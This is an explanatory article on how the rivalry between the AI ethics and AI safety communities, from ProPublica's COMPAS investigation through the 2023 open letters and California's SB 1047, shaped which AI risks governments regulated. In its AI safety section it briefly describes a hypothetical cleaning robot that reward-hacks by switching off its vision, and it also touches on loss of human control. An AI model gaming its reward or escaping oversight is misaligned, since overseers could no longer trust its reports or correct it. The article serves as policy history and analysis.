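# How the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety shaped which AI risks were regulated

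## The two communities and their quarrel, 2016 to 2025

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who warn that artificial intelligence can do serious harm. People in AI ethics work mainly on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on the discrimination, surveillance, fraud and wrongful automated decisions that systems already in use have caused. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic misuse, systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended, and the loss of human control. Many of them believe AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both communities took recognisable shape around 2016. Since then, members of each have accused the other of directing lawmakers' attention to the wrong dangers, while the European Union, the United States and Britain were writing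 their first general rules for AI.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference between the two communities mostly one of emphasis. He finds the hostility between them strange on its face, since both want AI to benefit society. Their different origins partly explain the antagonism.

### AI ethics

*Machine Bias*, a piece of journalism published by ProPublica in May 2016, is one of the founding texts of AI ethics. It investigated COMPAS, a program that courts and prisons in parts of the United States used to predict who would reoffend. COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, none of them about race, into a risk score. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The program was right 61 per cent of the time. It was wrong about equally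 often for black and white defendants, but in opposite directions. It had rated 44.9 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of the white ones. It had rated 47.7 per cent of the white defendants who did reoffend as lower risk, against 28.0 per cent of the black ones.

A Wisconsin judge who saw a man's high COMPAS score threw out his plea deal of a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said that would probably have been the sentence without COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind the program, rejected ProPublica's analysis. It also kept its calculations secret, so no defendant could check them.

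Much of the argument that followed was about what "fair" means, and an invented example shows why better data could not settle it. Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 go on to reoffend; in group B, 20 do. A program flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, a flagged person has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, which a company could fairly call equal treatment. But the program has also flagged 20 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. As long as the underlying rates differ and the program is imperfect, flags that are equally reliable in both groups will come with unequal error rates of one kind or another. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Who chooses, and whether the people affected have any say, are typical AI ethics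 questions.

Two years later, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The two standard collections of test faces were 79.6 and 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned, so the researchers built a balanced one. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women in it but at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, a gap that the average error would have hidden.

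The study appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called ACM FAccT, which met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The conference had grown out of a series of small workshops for computer scientists. The organisers expected more than 450 people, brought in lawyers and social scientists, and took sponsorship from Google and Facebook, among others. One of the two prize-winning papers examined software that helped a county in Pennsylvania screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The paper is typical of the field's interest in particular systems, the places that use them and the people they sort.

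### AI safety

A month after ProPublica's investigation, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted a paper on AI accidents. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate three causes. First, the designers may give the robot the wrong goal. It may then knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (a "negative side effect"), or switch off its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess ("reward hacking"). Second, the designers may know what they want but be unable to check the robot often, so it must learn from rare corrections that it may throw out stray sweet wrappers but must keep stray phones ("scalable oversight").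 Third, the way the robot learns may cause harm. It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens ("safe exploration"), or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous ("distributional shift").

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, says little about extinction, a risk that later headlines associated with AI safety. It argues that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. It describes the people who worried about superintelligence as a separate "futurist community". Near the end, it lists privacy, fairness and transparency as related safety problems, with "both urgency and great promise".

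The futurist community had its own founding event, a conference held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It was a sequel to a conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier. All three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge spoke or sat on panels (CSER, 2017). The conference produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (FLI, 2017), 23 short statements that researchers and others could sign. Principle 21 is that "catastrophic or existential risks" should be planned for in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 is that any system that can improve or copy itself should be strictly controlled.

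Thirteen of the 23 Asilomar principles are listed under "Ethics and Values". One gives people the right to control the data they generate. Under another, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. COMPAS, with its secret formula, would have struggled to meet that standard. In 2017 the people most worried about extinction were willing to endorse much of the AI ethics programme, at least on paper.

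### From Gebru's exit to the open letters

The first major public fight in AI ethics was with Google. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. The conflict was over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" A stochastic parrot is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. A draft reached reporters, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) sets out the paper's four complaints about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Training them uses a lot of electricity and benefits rich organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. They learn from so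 much internet text that nobody can audit it for racist and sexist language. They draw effort away from research on models that might need less data or achieve real understanding. Their fluency also makes it easy to fool people.

Google and Gebru gave different accounts of her exit, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email from each side. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had come in for review a day before its deadline instead of the usual two weeks, that it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that Gebru had set conditions for staying that Google would not meet. He called her departure a resignation. Gebru wrote that, in a meeting called at a few hours' notice, a senior manager had ordered her to retract the paper because of criticisms in a confidential document whose authors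 she was not allowed to know. She had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but Google cut off her email before she got back.

The accounts agree that her colleagues were alarmed that managers had stopped the paper and that she could not find out who had judged it. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she feared a chilling effect, because so many specialists in AI ethics worked for large technology companies. The episode did not involve AI safety, but it helps explain why people in AI ethics would later distrust warnings about AI that technology executives were willing to sign.

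By 2022 insiders took the hostility between the two communities for granted, but it startled newcomers. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, gave a talk in Texas that November, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. He said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were roughly synonymous. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström, who recounts the talk, thinks the joke is exaggerated but truer than one might wish. Aaronson's account is only one man's impression, but its date shows that the hostility preceded the open letters that made it famous.

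FLI published the first of those letters on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, according to the text in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, but no government imposed one.

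FLI cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other research, in support of its letter. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper together, published a joint reply on 31 March. Mitchell had also overseen ethical AI research at Google. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to tell synthetic media from real (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*), but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. They called FLI a "longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that a person in the far future counts for as much as a person alive today, and the four linked it to dreams of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people.

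Their own proposal focused on who is responsible. As summarised by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after her time at Google, it held that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also raised a separate objection, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a problem lawmakers would soon face too.

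In the second letter, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A surge of complaints followed the two letters, mostly that doomsday was crowding out everything else. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That year's FAccT conference issued its own statement on AI harms and policy.

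Some cooperation continued despite the quarrel. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system, wrote a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. FLI kept to its own position, though. Its September 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. By FLI's count, the statement has more than 106,000 signatures.

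### More than two camps

Dividing the dispute into two sides oversimplifies it. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the quarrel and use the capitalised terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" for the stereotypes that each side holds of the other. The stereotypical Ethics person thinks that the problems are social at root and that talk of powerful AI is hype, while the stereotypical Alignment person thinks that the problems are technical and that the hype is justified.

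They do find real disagreements beneath the caricature. The deepest, on their account, is over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Most people in AI safety expect this to become possible if the technology keeps advancing, while most in AI ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. People's estimates affect, among other things, how urgent they consider the matter, how they would divide funding, and whether they think someone who talks about extinction is arguing in good faith. The two communities also differ in values. AI safety leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

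The two communities disagree less about policy. Neither trusts technology companies to police themselves, both want robust regulation, and Bristow and colleagues find that they back many of the same proposals. Bristow and colleagues are arguing for reconciliation, and they withheld some of their references because the subject is so sensitive, so readers cannot check every accusation they report. Their finding has some independent support, since the "Stochastic Parrots" team and FLI agreed on watermarking during a public dispute.

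Many people also don't fit neatly into either community. Häggström has tried to work in both fields, though he admits that his heart is mostly in AI safety. Raji and Dobbe worked at the AI Now Institute, a centre of AI ethics in New York, but in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) they took three of Amodei and colleagues' categories and looked for real accidents that matched. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. Under the 2016 scheme this is unsafe exploration, because the system was learning by trial and error on a public street. The accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review their operators' behaviour but rarely did, and named an "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Raji and Dobbe shared a subject with AI safety researchers but seriously disagreed with them, concluding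 that the field looks too much at the developer's control over a machine and too little at the organisation around it.

A third group thinks both communities are wrong. A week after the extinction statement, Fortune (2023) counted at least three extremes: those trying to ward off doomsday, critics of the industry such as Meredith Whittaker, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and warned that regulation would create a government-blessed cartel. Häggström regards this accelerationism as a third pole and thinks the tension between the other two makes little sense without it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also describes three. Positions on AI can cross party lines too. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth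 Warren, the left-wing Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

The meaning of "AI safety" is also unsettled. The term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared it to "election integrity", which everybody supports and defines to suit themselves. Bristow and colleagues add that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. These differences make it hard to trace the AI safety community's influence through a statute's wording, because the community may have had no influence on a law with "safety" in its title and a good deal on one that never mentions extinction.

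### Three grades of "regulated"

"Regulated" is no less slippery. A risk can enter government at three grades:

- **Binding duty.** A law, or a rule with the force of law, obliges particular people or companies to do something or to refrain from it, and a regulator or a court can act against those who disobey.
- **Official guidance or voluntary commitment.** A government publishes a standard, or obtains a promise from companies. Anyone who ignores it risks embarrassment and little more.
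- **Public institution.** The state pays for a body, with its own staff and budget, to study the risk, test for it or police it.

COMPAS can illustrate all three grades. A statute forbidding judges to rely on a secret score would impose a binding duty. A handbook advising them to treat scores with caution would be guidance, and an office of statisticians who audit such programs would be an institution. In 2014 the US attorney general called for the federal sentencing commission to study risk scores, but ProPublica reports that the commission launched no study, which is why journalists did one. Private declarations, such as the Asilomar principles and the open letters, belong to none of the grades.

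Government action at one grade does not imply action at another. An institute can employ a hundred specialists but have no power to make a company give it access, and a law can impose a strict duty with nobody to enforce it. So a sentence like "governments took up existential risk and neglected discrimination" may be true at one grade and false at another.

### Uses, models and compute thresholds

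Lawmakers who want a binding duty also have to decide what triggers it. Under a use-based rule, the trigger is what somebody does with a system, such as scoring defendants, screening job applicants or matching faces for the police. The rule applies whether the system is little more than a spreadsheet or the most advanced model, and whoever sells or runs it for that purpose must comply. The EU's AI Act calls systems in such sensitive uses "high-risk".

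A model-based rule applies to the model itself, before anyone has decided what it will be used for. The duties fall on the developer, who might have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report the results and guard it against theft. The case for such rules is that a general-purpose model can write a school essay or a computer virus, so no list of uses drawn up in advance will cover it. Harm from a loss of control might also occur without any user choosing it. The obvious objection is that most people harmed by automated decisions so far were harmed by ordinary software.

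Use-based rules therefore roughly suit present harms, and model-based rules roughly suit the worries of AI safety researchers. There are exceptions on both sides. "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether language models can be too big, which is a question about models, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used the example of a robot cleaning an office, which is a specific use.

A model-based rule needs some way to pick out the models it covers, and here Mitchell's complaint about the pause letter bites. No inspector can measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The commonest answer is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. Engineers estimate that number with a simple product:

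operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is just over the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

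Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can work out how many operations a model will need before training starts, and because small companies and university laboratories fall well below them. But the amount of computation used in training is only a stand-in for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The thresholds also take no account of how a system is used. COMPAS, with its 137 questions, would fall short of either threshold by many orders of magnitude, as would every facial-analysis program that Buolamwini and Gebru tested.

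## What each side charged, and what each charge predicts

Some people in AI ethics think technology companies like compute thresholds because of what they leave out. This complaint is part of the displacement claim, that attention to existential risk pushed present harms out of regulation. Many people in AI safety answer with the coexistence claim, that attention to one kind of AI risk leaves attention to the other unchanged or raises it. Some come close to the obstruction claim, that attacks from AI ethics weakened support for laws on catastrophic risk. The outside-politics claim is that the dispute hardly mattered, because elections, industry lobbying and competition with China decided what governments regulated.

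### Displacement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. That week, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, charged that his warnings distracted people from the "handful of corporations" that control the technology and decide whom it serves (Fast Company, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*). Hinton had said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone could say this of harms that fall hardest on black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers.

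Joy Buolamwini also rejects that ranking. She told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the "x-risk" she worries about is "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. Those harms include slow deaths from lack of health care or housing. In an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, which AIPressRoom reprinted, she argued that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing ones.

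Neither of them explains how the shift happens. The fullest explanation is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, published in *Noema* in July 2023. Three of the four work at universities in Montreal and the other is a vice-president of Google. They object to making extinction risk a "global priority", as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 did, but not to researching it.

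**Attention is finite.** Richards and colleagues argue that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another, so public attention concentrates on a few topics. Extinction is frightening enough to become one of them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that attention to one topic does not always reduce attention to another. Extinction could come about in many ways, so people who start thinking about it may end up considering other risks too. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of exploited child workers. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because climate and child labour usually go to different ministries, whereas two AI bills may well go to the same committee.

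Both sides could be right about the same facts. In an invented example, a committee holds two hearings on AI one year, both about discrimination, and ten the next, four about discrimination and six about extinction. Discrimination's share of the AI hearings has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent, but the number of hearings about it has doubled. Anyone testing the claim has to say whether they are counting shares or totals. They also have to ask what the committee dropped to make room for eight more hearings, since it may have been a subject other than AI, such as housing.

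Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, so a law about one danger may use up the chance to legislate on another. It may also make other dangers harder to address. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing models openly, which make sense if the fear is an autonomous system beyond human control but could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. They conclude that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true."

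That conclusion does not follow from finite attention alone, because an hour spent on biased mortgage software is also an hour not spent on extinction risk. The conclusion depends on a further belief, which they do defend, that extinction is very unlikely and that dealing with today's problems will prevent much of the danger anyway.

Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students who helped to organise the extinction statement, answered the charge in *TIME*. Their article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argues that present harms and extinction share root causes: nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, and competition rewards companies for skipping checks. They cite a health system's program that was meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending to estimate need. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients, the program discriminated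 against them. On this view, a much more capable system with a badly chosen goal would be the same failure on a larger scale.

If the two kinds of risk share causes, one law might address both. Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. But checking a hiring program for racial bias and checking whether a model can help make a pathogen take different skills, and the law has to require them under different conditions. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxicity from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about extinction.

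**Expected-value calculations favour extinction risks.** A later version of the claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to multiplying the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be, then working on whichever gives the largest result. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, and the figure grows almost without limit if it includes the people who would otherwise live in future centuries. Wrongful benefit decisions score far lower, and a right to dignity cannot be given a score. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other".

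But 80 million is already an enormous number, and it doesn't include anyone unborn. So the dispute is less about future generations than about whether the 1 per cent estimate is meaningful. Loi and colleagues say such figures are expert opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the known odds of a coin toss. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent, which he considers far too high to dismiss as a remote possibility that matters only because the stakes are treated as infinite. He agrees that such estimates cannot determine policy on their own.

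It is also unclear how many lawmakers reason like this. Brookings judged in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and had moved away from it at that year's Paris summit. If so, philosophers and donors may have found this reasoning more persuasive than lawmakers did.

**Speculative risks benefit incumbents.** Loi and colleagues argue that talk of superintelligence does a company no harm in the near term, because its profits are safe if the technology stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. They say the company can also point to its safety research to avoid answering for more immediate harms. They cite Politico's reporting on the money and staff that one philanthropic network brought into government. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, says that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it asks for rules on artificial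 general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells.

The replies mostly address motive. Brauner and Chan note that most people who signed the extinction statement were academics outside industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence against a plot, but displacement does not require one, because a sincere warning can also take up a committee's time.

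A better reply is that the incumbents disagree with each other. A Google employee co-wrote the *Noema* essay with three others. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. Both sides draw comparisons with the tobacco industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* contrasts the cigarette executives who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research with AI executives, who advertise the danger themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, uses the tobacco industry to make the opposite charge, that big technology companies are drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. Both charges could be right about different companies, but then the industry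 has no single interest in which risk gets the most publicity.

Swoboda and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to test the displacement claim as an argument. They break it into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. They find little support for any of them. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", though they concede that some distraction is possible. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which is a party to the dispute. The four effects also leave out finite attention, which is central to the *Noema* argument. Swoboda and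 colleagues answer that point only in passing, so their paper weakens the claim about hype more than the one about crowded agendas.

### Coexistence

The modest version of the coexistence claim is that concern about extinction takes nothing away from work on discrimination. The more ambitious version is that it helps this work, because a frightening topic draws reporters, hearings and staff to AI as a whole, which gives people who have already drafted a discrimination bill a chance to advance it.

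Its supporters also think the two communities have a common opponent. Bengio argues that both want government to protect the public, and that those who oppose regulation often have a financial interest in speed. He says recent proposals tend to cover short-term and long-term risks together. Swoboda and colleagues give two examples. President Biden's executive order addressed bias, fraud and job losses alongside larger dangers. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues add that searches for AI ethics topics held steady or grew while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news, and that foundations kept funding AI ethics groups.

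These are fair points against anyone who expected present harms to vanish from politics. They are weaker against the claim that talk of extinction slowed the growth of work on discrimination. ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so that work could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without such talk. "Present harms" also covers very different problems. A law against fake election videos addresses a present harm but does nothing for a tenant rejected by a scoring program.

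### Obstruction

Nobody in AI safety seems to have set out the obstruction claim as fully as the *Noema* essay set out displacement, so part of the argument is reconstructed here. Supporters of a law on catastrophic risk have to overcome opposition from a rich industry, so they need every independent expert they can find. If respected AI researchers call the risk science fiction, a hesitant legislator has a respectable reason to vote no. If they also call it industry hype, any company that supports the bill makes it look worse. That might be enough to defeat the bill if the vote is close or the governor is undecided.

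Three writers each make part of this case. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) complained that people met the prospect of uncontrolled superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. Bengio comes closest to the full claim. He writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks, and that infighting among those who want to protect the public "greatly decreases the chances" of public oversight. But he names no law that was lost this way, and just before this passage he blames the technology lobby for defeating or diluting legislation in many countries. Alexander mainly argues that the hype charge is false, and doesn't show that it lost anyone a vote.

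The obstruction charge is thinly documented as a claim about particular laws. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Aguirre (2024), executive director of the AI safety organization FLI, attributed the veto to "furious lobbying" by companies and did not mention AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does not list obstruction among the main tensions in the dispute either. It names two, the "Distraction Argument" and a "Scoping Argument", the claim that the recommendations of AI ethics may not be tractable.

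SB 1047 is still the best place to look for it. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) says the bill exposed divisions within the AI community. Alex Hanna, head of research at DAIR, told KQED that it showed lawmakers concentrating too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. Newsom's explanation of his veto was somewhat similar. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that a bill aimed at the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. But he also said the bill could burden the state's AI companies, and we can't tell from the similarity between his argument and Hanna's who persuaded him, or whether he already held that view.

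A rival explanation for any resistance AI safety met is that AI safety caused it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying safety so closely to extinction may turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Techdirt's *2024* makes the harsher charge that alarmists "flooded the zone" and brought a backlash on themselves. If that is right, the bills would have met the same resistance even if everyone in AI ethics had kept silent. To support the obstruction claim, someone would have to show that the critics changed the minds of people the safety message had not already put off.

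### Outside politics

Many people close to the legislation saw both communities as minor players. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, written in August 2024 while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, focuses on money. It compares an estimated $144 million in total funding for AI safety start-ups and non-profits in 2022 with roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023 alone, and €113 million that technology firms spent in a year on lobbying the EU. The comparison is rough, since the AI safety figure covers everything those groups did and the other two cover only lobbying. If anything, it understates the gap in lobbying money.

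In the same article, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, observes that Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology for decades, apart from its law on TikTok. His point is strong because no extinction debate distracted from privacy and net neutrality bills, and Congress left those issues to the states as well. In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress from California, several of whom had taken a lot of money from the technology industry, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it reached him.

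Competition between countries also discourages regulation. Joep Meindertsma, who has protested outside OpenAI's offices and runs a campaign group that wants to pause AI development, told KQED that governments avoid regulating their companies because they fear that other countries will keep racing. He called this the "most toxic" part of the situation, and he did not blame rival campaigners.

Lobbying and rivalry with China explain why laws fail better than they explain why lawmakers who do act choose one risk over another, or why one text addresses discrimination and another catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the split between the communities increasingly shapes which risks governments prioritise and which they sideline. Lobbyists also need arguments, and public disagreement between experts supplies many. The outside-politics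 claim can therefore be stated more or less strongly. The strong version is that the communities made no difference at all. A weaker version is that money and elections decided how much regulation there would be, while the communities had some influence over its contents.

### Testing the claims

Displacement predicts that duties on discrimination shrink where duties on catastrophic risk grow, and that the growth of one causes the other to shrink. The causal claim is harder to establish. California's 2024 session appears at first to fit the prediction, because the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, while AB 2930, a bill to outlaw discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, died.

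KQED's account of why AB 2930 failed suggests a different cause. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, but AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in other industries, including a health insurer, a dating app and the drug maker Pfizer. Such broad opposition is to be expected for a use-based rule, because it applies to every business that uses the software. A Senate committee narrowed the bill to employment, and its sponsor withdrew it. Samantha Gordon, whose organisation had lobbied for AB 2930, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress, which would be surprising if she thought that bill had pushed hers aside.

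Evidence of displacement would be a draft that drops a duty on discrimination as it adds one on catastrophic risk, or a negotiator's admission of trading one for the other. The lack of a correlation would not rule out displacement, because even if both kinds of duty grew, duties on discrimination might have grown faster without the extinction debate. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads about extinction, but they measure readers' opinions rather than legislators' choices.

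More than one of these claims can be true. The rivalry may have hurt both communities, in which case displacement and obstruction would both be partly true. Coexistence and outside politics are easy to confuse because the two kinds of duty may increase together under either one. If a new government or a lobbying campaign removes both kinds at once, regardless of what the communities are saying, that is evidence for outside politics over coexistence.

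| Claim | Legal texts | Funding | Testimony | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | Duties on discrimination shrink or stall as duties on catastrophic risk grow, and drafts or negotiators show that one made way for the other | Donors move money from AI ethics groups to AI safety groups | Legislators who hear about extinction spend less time on present harms than they did before | People who read about extinction care less about present harms |
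| **Coexistence** | Lawmakers adopt both kinds of duty, often in the same text | Money for AI ethics holds steady or grows as money for AI safety grows | Hearings multiply, and the same witnesses raise both kinds of risk | Reading about extinction leaves concern about present harms unchanged or raises it |
| **Obstruction** | Bills on catastrophic risk fail or lose provisions, and the people who decided cite criticism from AI ethics | Donors leave AI safety groups and give the criticism as their reason | AI ethics witnesses oppose such bills, and legislators repeat their arguments | People who read that extinction risk is hype become less willing to support laws against it |
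| **Outside politics** | Both kinds of duty rise and fall together with elections, lobbying and fear of China | Lobbying budgets predict results better than grants to either community do | Companies and competition with China take up much of the time, and what other witnesses say changes little | Majorities favour regulation, and lawmakers still do not pass it |

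## How separate the two research communities are

The displacement and obstruction claims both assume that AI ethics and AI safety are separate enough to interfere with each other. The evidence for that so far comes mostly from letters, essays and blog posts by prominent people, who may be more quarrelsome than their colleagues. Two studies looked at ordinary research papers. One counted who writes papers with whom, and the other used a language model to score how each of thousands of papers dealt with the other community.

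### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller posted *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025 and published it in conference proceedings the following July. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove matches that were about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

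Roytburg and Miller labelled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure" safety, those that matched only ethics keywords "pure" ethics, and the other 609 "mixed". They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They then excluded authors with only one paper and drew a network of the remaining 4,564, linking any two who had written a paper together.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same community. If two groups of roughly equal size chose their co-authors without regard to field, this share would be about 50 per cent. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

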